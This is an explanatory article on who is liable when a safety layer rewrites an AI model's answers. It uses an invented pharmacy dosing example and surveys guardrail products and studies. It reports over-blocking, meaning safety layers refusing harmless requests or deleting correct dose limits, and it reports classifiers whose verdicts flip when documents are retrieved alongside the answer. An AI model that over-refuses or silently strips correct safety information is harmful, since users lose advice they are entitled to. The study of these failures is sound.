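# Who is responsible when an add-on safety layer rewrites an AI model's answers

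## What is an add-on safety layer, and who are the parties?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most businesses that offer one to their customers rent it from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They reach it over an API, a connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Many also add a safety layer, a separate module that checks the model's answers and can block them, mask parts of them or rewrite them before the user sees them. The user may therefore see a different answer from the one the model produced, and the company that changed it may be neither the model's maker nor the business that runs the website. If the changed answer harms someone, a court might order any of several companies to pay.

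### From question to delivered answer

With a customer service chatbot, for example, the deployer is the business that offers it to the public. When a user types a question into the deployer's website, it goes to software written by the application developer, the firm that combined the model, the safety layer and other parts into one product. The application usually sends the question to the safety layer first, to check for private data or attempts to trick the model. The layer vendor makes and supplies this layer. If the check finds nothing, the application forwards the question, with some instructions of its own, to the model provider, the firm that trained the model. The model's response is the draft answer. The application sends the draft to the safety layer for a second check and then shows the user the delivered answer, which may be the draft, an edited version of it or a refusal.

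The layer often doesn't communicate with the user directly. According to Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor*, the application submits the model's text to Model Armor, Google's safety layer, and receives an analysis. The application's own code then determines whether the user sees the response. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a layer that also returns text. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the application gets back an empty result if the layer took no action, the same text with a placeholder for something like a person's name if it only masked something, and a canned message if it blocked the content. Other layers write new wording.

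The developer, as the vendor's customer, also helps decide how strict the layer is. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, customers choose how confident the system must be before it flags a text. The most sensitive setting flags anything with even a slight indication of a violation, and Google Cloud advises against it for general categories of harmful content because it tends to block harmless text. A bad edit may therefore come from the vendor's detector, the developer's setting, or the application's handling of the result.

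Other firms may be involved in between. Bifrost sells a gateway, software that routes traffic between applications and models. In the setup described in Bifrost's *Google Model Armor*, Google holds the rule template, while the gateway calls Model Armor and blocks or rewrites the response based on the result. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), point out that each company in such a chain can typically see and control only the part it manages.

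### Why companies buy a separate layer

Model providers already train their models to refuse some requests, but a business may add a second safeguard to enforce rules of its own. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a banking assistant that should avoid investment advice, a restriction that would make little sense in a general-purpose model. A business may also use several models, or expect to change models, and want the same rules for all of them. When AWS made its layer available separately in 2024, its vice president Vasi Philomin told VentureBeat, in *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*, that customers could apply it to any model, and that "it could even be OpenAI's models".

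One firm may hold several roles. Google trains the Gemini models, and Google Cloud offers *Model Armor*, a safety layer for Gemini and for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is therefore both model provider and layer vendor when a product uses Model Armor with Gemini, but only layer vendor when the product uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model. A retailer with its own programmers may be both deployer and application developer. It is therefore safer to assign roles by what a company did with a particular answer than by what kind of company it is.

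Authors also use different names for the roles. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts a model to a specific use. They note that the EU's AI Act applies the word to the business that puts the finished system to use, which is closer to the sense above.

### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

The following example is invented, but its medical limits are real. A pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant on its website. A software firm built the assistant from a rented model and a safety layer made by a third company. The layer has a rule that removes information about overdoses to protect people who may want to harm themselves.

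A customer mentions having cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, and two messages later asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The draft answer gives the usual maximum of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, a lower limit of six for people with cirrhosis whose liver still works, and advice to get medical help after taking too much. The layer removes the lower limit and the advice. The customer reads only that adults can take eight tablets, takes that amount daily for several days, and goes to hospital with liver damage.

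The general limit comes from the British NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, which also warns that the drug may not suit people with a liver condition and tells anyone who has taken more than the packet dose to seek urgent advice. The lower limit comes from *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, published by Ireland's health service, the HSE. It sets a maximum of 1 g three times daily for cirrhosis in which the liver still works, and 1 g twice daily for advanced disease.

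Doctors do not entirely agree on these figures. A 2026 review, *Navigating Chronic Pain in Patients with Cirrhosis*, cites small studies in which patients with chronic liver disease tolerated 2 to 4 g a day for short periods. A real claimant would need medical evidence that the tablets caused the damage, but the example assumes that they did.

The same injury could come about in other ways, and the likely defendants change with them. The table sets out five versions.

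| Case | Draft answer | What the safety layer does | Delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A correct draft is spoiled | Correct: eight tablets, six with cirrhosis, get help after too much | Mistakes the liver limit for overdose information and deletes it with the advice on getting help | Eight tablets, with no exception |
| B. A wrong draft passes unchanged | Wrong: eight tablets, also with cirrhosis | Checks the text and takes no action | The same wrong text |
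| C. A different error replaces a wrong draft | Wrong: twelve tablets for any adult | Replaces the sentence with "eight tablets are safe for every adult" | A new error, dangerous to fewer people |
| D. Draft and rule are each sound, but the edited text misleads | Correct, but the liver limit appears inside a sentence on what counts as an overdose | Deletes that sentence, as its rule requires | Eight tablets for "most adults", with no word on who is excepted |
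| E. The layer was off | Wrong: twelve tablets for any adult | Nothing | Twelve tablets |

Cases A and D produce almost the same delivered answer, but for different reasons. In case A, the layer misread a sentence that its rule should have left alone. In case D, it did what its maker intended, and a reviewer who tested the model and the layer separately might find no fault in either. Neumann and Singh warn that such behaviour may not appear when auditors examine each component in isolation. The design of some current products shows how this could happen. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor inspects every prompt and response independently and keeps no track of the conversation. A layer built that way could not connect the customer's earlier mention of cirrhosis with the sentence it was about to remove.

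A less obvious variant of Case E can occur when Model Armor runs in "inspect only" mode, in which it logs a violation but lets the text through. Google Cloud recommends starting in this mode to learn how often the filters would block something. If a deployer then forgot to change the setting, a dangerous answer would be logged but would still reach the customer.

### The legal ideas

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. In the Taskforce's view, the developer of a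 narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually is not if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A paracetamol assistant is a narrowly targeted application.

Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The classic American version, which most states have adopted, is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the section, as reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even after taking "all possible care", but only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. That condition matters when someone else's software has edited the output.

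The claimant still has to prove a defect. The Institute's later Restatement, from 1998, recognises three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. If one release of the safety layer went out with a corrupted rule file, that might qualify.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. An overdose rule that deletes dose limits, where a narrower rule would have served, is a candidate.
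- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The vendor might have failed to tell developers that the layer reads each message on its own.

The choice of category can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a driver had won $215,380 after the rear axle of a nearly new truck came apart. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Under Texas law, a product's failure alone does not generally prove a defect. A pharmacy customer in Texas who could show only that the delivered answer was wrong would face the same difficulty.

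Applying product liability law to AI requires caution. Under the American Law Institute's *Torts Third*, the seller of a sound component is generally not liable for a defective finished product unless the seller took a substantial part in integrating the component. It is also unsettled in the United States whether AI models are products at all, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Ramakrishnan adds that the word "strict" overstates the liability, since the tests for design and warning defects come close to negligence.

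Both kinds of claim require causation. An act is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *New statement on liability for AI harms*, notes that English law also requires that no intervening act has broken the chain of causation between the act and the harm. A harm can have more than one but-for cause. In case D, the customer would have seen the liver limit if either the model had put it in a separate sentence or the layer had had no such rule. In case B, the model's error and the layer's failure to catch it are both but-for causes, provided that a working layer would have caught the error.

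In a negligence claim, the carelessness itself must have caused the harm. If the layer vendor skipped a round of testing, the customer has to show that the testing would have led to a different answer. Ramakrishnan observes that courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

Several companies may be liable for one injury. Suppose a court puts the customer's loss at $100,000 and finds the layer vendor 50% responsible, the application developer 30% and the pharmacy 20%. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them, but no more than that in total. IRMI's *joint and several liability* notes that only some US states apply this rule. If the pharmacy pays the full amount, it may then seek contribution, which means recovering the others' shares of $50,000 from the vendor and $30,000 from the developer. If the vendor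 is bankrupt, the pharmacy may have to absorb the vendor's share. Where each company owes only its own share, the customer bears that $50,000 loss instead.

Contribution can matter even to a defendant that did nothing wrong. In an example from the Taskforce's statement, reported by the law firm Mills & Reeve, an NHS trust cannot avoid liability for a defective AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, but it may seek a contribution from that developer.

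### Liability and accountability

Liability determines who pays, while accountability determines who has to explain what happened, keep the records and correct the fault. The two can fall on different companies. If the pharmacy pays the injured customer but nobody tells the layer vendor, the rule stays the same and the next person with cirrhosis may get the same answer.

Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation rather than claims for damages, explain why it is hard to decide who is accountable. Model developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, but they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. The businesses that use the finished system know their own use best but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. Each firm keeps some of this knowledge confidential for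 commercial reasons, and some risks arise only when the parts interact, as in case D. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the system, but would have regulators also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

The EU's AI Act already divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt doubt that this is enough for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many of the duties depend on one company disclosing information to the next, and they think this does not adequately address responsibility spread across so many parties.

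Google Cloud states that Model Armor discards the text it has analysed unless the customer turns on logging. The vendor of such a layer may therefore have no copy of the pharmacy's draft answer. If the application developer did not keep one either, it may be impossible to show whether the model omitted the liver limit or the layer deleted it.

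## How does a safety layer rewrite an answer, and what errors does it add?

A safety layer can block a draft answer, mask part of it, correct it against a source document, or rewrite it freely. These actions differ in how much of the delivered wording comes from the layer and whether the user can tell that anything changed. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's draft greets a customer by name and gives a limit of eight tablets a day, or six for someone with cirrhosis.

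- Blocking replaces the whole answer with a standard message. The customer learns nothing about the dose, but knows that something is missing.
- Masking covers a detail, such as the customer's name, with a placeholder. If the detector mistakes the dose for private data, the customer sees a gap where the number should be.
- Correction compares the draft with a document that the developer supplies, and changes or removes sentences that the document does not support. The result looks like ordinary prose.
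- Free rewriting passes the draft to a language model that writes a new version. Any word may change, and the customer has no way of noticing.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) surveys the available tools. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard sort text into harm categories and block or flag it. Toolkits such as Guardrails AI combine several checks and can also repair the text. Many of these checks are trained models that make mistakes, so an error can arise in the decision to change a text or in the change itself.

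### Correction against a source document

Microsoft's Azure cloud business offers a layer that checks "groundedness", meaning whether supplied documents support an answer. In September 2024 it added a correction feature, which is still in preview. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes how it works. The developer connects the application to its documents and turns the feature on. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, it triggers a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the documents. If the documents contain nothing related, the system may delete the sentence. Otherwise the model rewrites it to agree with them before the user sees the original. The post's reason for rewriting instead of deleting is that deletion can leave the remaining text incoherent.

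Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* illustrates the feature with an invented product. The draft reads "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1", the source document gives the version as v2.2, and the feature returns the sentence with v2.2. This improves the answer if the document is current, but the feature checks whether the draft agrees with the document, not whether the draft is true. If the company had released v2.2 and the draft correctly said so, but the developer's document was an old release note that gave v2.1, the same procedure would change the correct v2.2 to v2.1.

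In the pharmacy, the old document might be a leaflet with no separate limit for cirrhosis. The detector would find no support for the cirrhosis limit in the answer, and the system might delete it, with the same result as in case A. The detector and the rewriting model would have worked as designed, but the fault would lie in a file that the developer chose. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, particularly in healthcare.

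In another of Microsoft's examples, the correction leaves out a date. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the draft answers 5%. The source gives a rate of 4.5% "as of July 2024", but the corrected answer is just "The interest rate is 4.5%". A user who read this in 2026 would take a two-year-old figure for the current one.

### Free rewriting and the Aligner method

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to train one small model to rewrite the answers of many others. Each training example contains a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The Peking University group collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving answers that already met the principles unchanged.

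The rewriting module, written μ, gives a probability to each possible correction of a given answer. Training adjusts its parameters φ to minimise the loss

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where E is the average over all triples. If the module gives the reference correction a probability of 0.5, that triple adds 0.69 to the total before averaging; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The loss has no separate term for factual accuracy. The module learns to preserve facts only as far as the people and models who wrote the corrections preserved them.

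Once the module sits behind a model π, the two together produce a delivered answer with probability

π'(y_c | x) = Σ μ(y_c | y_o, x) · π(y_o | x)

The sum runs over every draft y_o the model might write. It is at least as large as any one of its terms, so −log π' is at most −log μ − log π for any single draft. The −log π term doesn't depend on φ, so Ji and colleagues can lower this upper bound by training the module alone, without access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This lets a vendor build a rewriter for a model it can reach only over an API.

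To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose the model gives a wrong dose in 10% of its drafts. The module leaves 40% of those wrong and makes 5% of the correct drafts wrong. The share of delivered answers that are wrong is then 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5%. The module has lowered the error rate, but it introduced more than half of the remaining errors, and these reach customers who would have received a correct answer without it.

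To discourage needless changes, Ji and colleagues first train the module to copy, using examples in which the "corrected" answer is identical to the original, and then train it on real corrections. This warm-up improved the final results, most of all with 10,000 to 50,000 examples, though the group found the right proportion hard to determine. By strengthening or weakening a pattern in the finished module's internal activity, the group could also move its output gradually from a plain copy to a heavy revision.

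The paper reports tests of modules with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 11 models. The 7-billion-parameter module raised harmlessness scores by an average of 23.8%. For helpfulness, the paper gives two different average gains, 68.9% and 21.9%. The higher figure matches the average for tests of empathy and dialogue reasoning. The lower one, which is more relevant to a safety layer, matches the average for helpfulness on two sets of safety questions.

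The results for factual reliability were more mixed. The table shows the changes on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Module size | GPT-4 | Alpaca-7B | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | −0.5% | +10.0% | +4.5% |
| 7B | −1.2% | +11.8% | +4.0% |
| 13B | −0.2% | +16.9% | +6.0% |

On one of the safety question sets, the 7B module also lowered the helpfulness scores of Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6%, Llama2-7B-Chat by 5.7% and Vicuna-33B by 1.0%. The GPT-4 losses are small enough to be due to chance, but they appear at all three sizes. Alpaca, a much weaker model, gained a lot. A likely explanation is that a small rewriter has few facts to add to a stronger model's answers. Ji and colleagues conclude that their module adds no false information, but the GPT-4 results do not quite support this. They left multi-turn conversations to future work, so their results do not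 cover cases like that of the pharmacy customer, who mentioned cirrhosis two messages before asking about the dose.

Other developers have since extended the method. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time and feeds each correction back to the model. The model continues from the corrected text, so only its first sentence is drafted independently of the module. clinic-research's *Aligner-Med Model Card* describes a 2B module for medical answers, trained with the Aligner method and meant for both open models and those accessed through an API.

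*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that rewrites a model's answers to teenagers. A classifier first assigns the user's message to one of five areas, such as self-harm or substance use. If the model's answer is safe, it passes through unchanged. If it is unsafe, the system rewrites it using two sets of rules for that area, one for what to remove and one for what protective advice to add. The classifier chose the right area about 85% of the time, so for roughly one message in seven, any rewrite would follow rules for the wrong area. CR4T also rewrites refusals, because a bare refusal can leave a teenager in distress without help. The layer may therefore answer a message that the provider's model declined to answer.

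### Correction inside the model

In September 2026, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues from IBM Research and the University of California, Santa Cruz published *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, which describes a design that moves the corrector into the model. The design uses adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. An adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B, to a matrix of weights W₀, so the model calculates with W₀ + AB. Training changes only A and B, which usually hold less than 1% as many numbers as the model.

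The model first writes a draft as usual. A router, itself an adapter, then assigns the draft to one of six harm categories, among them violence, profanity and social bias, or to none. The highest-scoring category determines which correction adapter writes the new answer. If the router finds no harm, the system can return the draft. Each adapter acts only on text after a special marker, so the system can save time by reusing the calculations already made for the conversation.

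The router reached an F1 score above 80% on three safety datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly with the share of real cases found. The router therefore still sends some answers to the wrong corrector or to none. The system also handles only one harm at a time, so if an answer is both violent and biased, the system corrects only one problem.

The evidence on the quality of the corrections is weaker. Two language models compared each original answer with its correction and chose the better one with respect to the harm in question. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on harm might miss whether the new answer still addresses the question. The training data may add to this problem. For all three data sets, the group paired an unsafe answer with a separate safe answer to the same question and treated the second as a correction of the first. From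 such pairs, the adapter learns to replace an answer but learns little about keeping its sound parts.

This kind of module runs inside the same copy of the model and changes the calculations that produce the text. Whoever installs it needs access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have unless the provider offers the service. But the original weights stay the same, and the operator can remove the adapters. The design is therefore between an external filter and a retrained model, which will matter for the EU's rules on modification.

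### Errors in deciding what to change

Many applications retrieve documents and give them to the model with the user's question, and these documents can also affect the safety layer. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five language models as safety classifiers. They took 6,795 harmful questions, added five passages from the English Wikipedia to each, and collected about 54,000 answers from eight models. Each classifier then judged every answer twice, once with only the question and once with the passages as well. The two verdicts should have matched, since the answer was the same.

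Adding retrieved passages flipped the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15% across classifiers. The group checked 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% went from correct to wrong, often because the classifier now missed harmful content. If the sample is representative, about five verdicts in a hundred got worse and three got better. Classifiers that judged only the questions flipped more often, in 10.9% of cases. Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and neither more reasoning effort nor a warning in the instructions helped much. All the questions were harmful, so the 8.4% is not an error rate for ordinary traffic, but it does show that a vendor's test without retrieved documents can be a poor guide to how the layer will perform with them.

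A detector may also react to the question instead of the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier trained to check answers word by word. When given pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. In its training data, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the classifier could do well in training by judging only the question. The researchers then trained it on about 106,000 more answers built around its mistakes. Averaging the old and new versions raised the F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms by 38%.

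Lenin and colleagues mention that such a classifier might obstruct legitimate users, such as a nurse asking about overdose thresholds. The pharmacy customer is in a similar position. The classifier only supplies a score, and the application determines whether to stop the answer, replace the rest or send it for review. Stopping is also risky when the dose comes before the exceptions, because the customer may have read the dose but not the exceptions.

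Over-blocking is the broader form of this problem. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, gave harmless requests that sound dangerous to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both images and text. Several safety layers that check only the request substantially increased the number of refusals. A harmful request does not always lead to a harmful answer either, because the model may refuse or reply with a warning. Li and Zhan's alternative predicts from the model's internal activity whether the coming answer will be harmful, so it needs access to the inside of the model, as IBM's adapters do.

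### Does rewriting preserve the facts?

Rewriting can make an answer safer but less useful. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored 4,276 answers from four models on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability, and tried to repair the 426 that scored below 7 out of 10. Asking the same model again without feedback brought 49.1% of them up to standard. A separate safety model that used the scores to rewrite the answers brought 96.9% up to standard, but its rewriting lowered the average usefulness rating from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5.

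When the original model used the feedback to revise its own answer, usefulness did not suffer, but only 60.3% of the answers reached the standard. Of the 169 that still failed, 21 had become worse. Verma and colleagues had a language model do the rating, so their figures are weak evidence of whether a particular dose or warning survived. The Aligner tests had shown a similar trade-off with GPT-4, in which self-criticism improved helpfulness more than the separate module did but improved harmlessness less.

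The closest medical evidence comes from a November 2026 test on heart disease. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a system that checks an answer claim by claim. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and compared them with passages from four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims the checker rejected, in up to three rounds. The group ran every question three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines, producing 1,920 final answers.

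They reviewed all 606 first-round rejections by hand and found that only 284 were real errors. In 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong. Another 50 claims had support in other medical sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline, which is the SuperWidget problem again. Depending on the search method, between 44.7% and 50.6% of rejections were justified.

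Many of the 235 mistaken rejections were repeats, and they covered 75 distinct claims. Rewriting turned 15 of these correct claims into errors and weakened another 17. Among the claims that the checker still rejected in the final answers, the group found 49 real errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them (35%). Masimov and colleagues explain that when the checker rejects a correct claim, the rewriter is told to fix it and may make it wrong.

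The system still did more good than harm. These 49 errors appeared in only 32 final answers, or 1.7%. The group calls this roughly a tenfold reduction, but that compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counting claims in both cases, errors fell from 284 to 49, or by about five-sixths. The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts found five errors. After weighting, this suggests that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, though the estimate is very uncertain. The same doctor confirmed the real errors in the main review, and no second clinician took part.

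The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the known errors, and all three runs caught only about 12% of the errors that at least one of them caught. Two customers who ask the same question might therefore receive different corrections, which makes it harder to find the cause of a harm later.

A second medical study, *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026), had language models make doctors' replies to 163 prostate cancer patients more empathetic while keeping their meaning. The models were not safety layers, but they had the same task of changing the wording and keeping the content. Two urologists reviewed the replies edited by one model, Llama 3.1, and flagged 32 for possibly invented or clinically inaccurate content. The most common problem was a suggestion for follow-up care that the doctor had not made.

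Luo and colleagues also measured the share of the original's facts that survived (recall) and the share of the new text's facts that the original supported (precision). Three of the four models kept only 78% to 80% of the doctors' 934 facts, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their versions had no basis in the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 91.5%, and 9.5% of the facts in its version were unsupported. These figures come from an automatic checker. In a sample, human reviewers confirmed about 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions it had reported, so the actual losses may be somewhat smaller. Stricter instructions also helped, though the group tested their effect on facts only with a small set of general questions.

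Evaluating a safety layer requires both precision and recall. In case A, the delivered answer keeps only one of the draft's three facts, the general limit. Its precision is 100%, because the draft supports everything in it, but its recall is one third. A vendor that checked only for invented statements would miss the two omitted facts.

Other recent work covers parts of the problem. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use several AI agents to find and correct errors in clinical notes, and score whether the critical keywords are correct. This tests how well the agents repair faulty text more than whether they preserve correct text. *FactCorrector* (2026) includes a test closer to what a pharmacy would need. It gives the corrector answers already known to be true and measures whether the output still means the same. No published 2026 test seems to have done this for a commercial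 safety layer that rewrites medical answers for patients, so the rate at which such products spoil correct advice is unknown.

### Errors that pass from one component to the next

The studies above mostly test one layer at a time, but a real product combines many components. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how these components' effects build on each other. One component may add information, such as retrieved documents, and another may change how the model handles it. Others add the user's history, remove content or alter the format. The combined effect can be hard to predict from any one component.

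They give the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late work. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and the model writes a reply to match. A passing complaint has become a formal report, although each component may have done what its maker intended. The example is hypothetical, but the experiments provide evidence for individual steps like these. She and colleagues showed that retrieved documents can change a classifier's verdict, and Masimov and colleagues showed that a checker's mistake can cause an error in the rewritten answer.

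In the pharmacy, the developer might add a search tool that retrieves a general leaflet on paracetamol poisoning. When the leaflet appears alongside the answer, the layer might classify the cirrhosis limit as overdose information and remove it, although the same sentence passed in the vendor's tests. A rewriting module might then reword the answer so that the omission isn't noticeable.

The error can also affect later answers. In the speed tests of IBM's adapters, the system added each corrected answer to the conversation, and the model used that text for its next reply. If the pharmacy assistant worked this way and the customer asked whether the advice also applied to someone with liver disease, the model would work from a version of its earlier answer without the lower limit.

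## How can one tell which layer caused the harm?

The simplest evidence is a stored copy of the model's draft answer, which can be compared with the delivered answer. If only the delivered answer is dangerous, the error arose after the model finished. If the two texts are identical, the model wrote the error and no later layer corrected it.

This comparison sorts the five versions of the pharmacy case into three groups. In cases A and D, the draft was correct, but its liver limit was removed before the answer reached the customer. In cases B and E, the customer received a wrong draft unchanged. In case C, the draft and the delivered answer are both wrong, but in different ways. An investigator cannot tell A from D by the texts alone, because a correct sentence disappears in both. Telling them apart also requires the layer's rule and an explanation of what its maker meant it to remove. The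 texts are also not enough to tell B from E, since an unchanged answer looks the same whether the layer checked it or was off.

The application's code may also have made the change, since it handles the layer's result and might delete more than that result required. The record should therefore include what the layer returned.

### What a usable record contains

| Item | Who is likely to hold it | What it helps to establish |
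|---|---|---|
| The conversation, the application's instructions and any retrieved documents | Application developer | What the model and the layer had to work with |
| Draft answer | Application developer, or the model provider if it keeps copies | Whether the model made the error |
| The layer's result, including the rule that fired | Application developer, sometimes the layer vendor | Whether the layer acted, and why |
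| Delivered answer | Application developer or deployer; the customer may have a screenshot | What the customer relied on |
| Exact model version and sampling settings | Model provider for the version, application developer for the settings | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Layer version, rule text and strictness setting | Layer vendor for the version, application developer for the setting | Whose decision led to the edit |
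| Time and request number | Each company, for its own part | Which entries in different logs belong together |

The conversation matters because the delivered answer looks harmless without the customer's earlier message about cirrhosis.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a full record of a run helps in finding the cause of a failure. The researchers collected 220 failed runs of three AI agent systems, and experts labelled the component and the step responsible for each failure. A program built on a language model then tried to identify both. With the full record, it named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the components' outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The researchers also reviewed 184 failures from an older collection that contained only outputs, and concluded that developers could not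 reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, because they may link an identifiable customer to a liver disease. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives health data extra protection and requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A company may refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but this helps only if the data still exists when someone complains. In England, an injured person normally has three years to sue. If the developer deletes chats after 30 days, it may have nothing left to disclose when a court orders it to.

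Partial records can leave out the evidence needed to tell which layer caused the harm. If the application masks health details before it saves a conversation, the word "cirrhosis" may disappear, and nobody can then reproduce the exchange. Saving only the answers that the layer changed would leave out cases B and E, where the complaint is that the layer did nothing. A company could also store a hash, a short code calculated from a text. It can confirm that a copy produced later is genuine, but it cannot recover a lost draft.

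### Running the request again

If the record is incomplete, an investigator can rerun the request with one part removed or replaced, a method called counterfactual replay. If the harmful answer appears only when the layer is on, the layer is probably a but-for cause.

If the model's draft was stored, the investigator can read what the customer would have received without the safety layer, and doesn't need to rerun the model. If the draft is lost, the model has to write a new one, which may be different.

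Models normally choose each word partly at random. An operator can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most probable word each time. But tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. The batch size slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally probable.

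All 1,000 answers were identical when the software calculated the same way at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one version of this fix slows a model down by about 34% on average. A developer that runs its own model can accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer the option.

Because a model's answers vary between runs, a replay needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, included one in a test with AI agents that handle refunds and stock for a simulated online shop. A second model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the system restores the shop to its state just before that step, applies the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.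 The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the correction. The placebo matters because agents restarted at a random step with their original action succeeded in 27.7% of reruns. In one case, the agent succeeded in three of five placebo runs and in none of the five runs with the proposed correction.

Suppose the pharmacy's investigator repeats the request ten times with the layer off and gets nine safe answers. This proves little until the investigator also repeats it ten times with the layer on. If six of those answers are safe, turning the layer off produced about three more safe answers in ten.

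The result also depends on how the investigator changes a part. The basic method in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) is to rerun a component and see whether the outcome changes. Rerunning an early step also leads to new decisions later, so Shah looks for the last step at which a rerun still changes the outcome. This works poorly for a layer that always treats the same text the same way. In case A, the layer would delete the liver limit from the stored draft every time, while a differently worded draft might get through. The method would then identify the model as the cause, although the layer misread a correct sentence. To test such a layer, the investigator has to remove or replace it, which Shah's system also allows.

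The old model may no longer be available either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 connections to commercially hosted models over more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities used to choose it. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the model has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 connections. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

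A hosted model can change through further training, compression to save computing costs, or new hidden instructions, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explains. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in compliance documents may therefore not be the one customers use. A hosted safety layer can change in the same way. Trying to reproduce a March answer in October tests the March product only if both suppliers have kept the old versions.

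### Dividing the harm between model and layer

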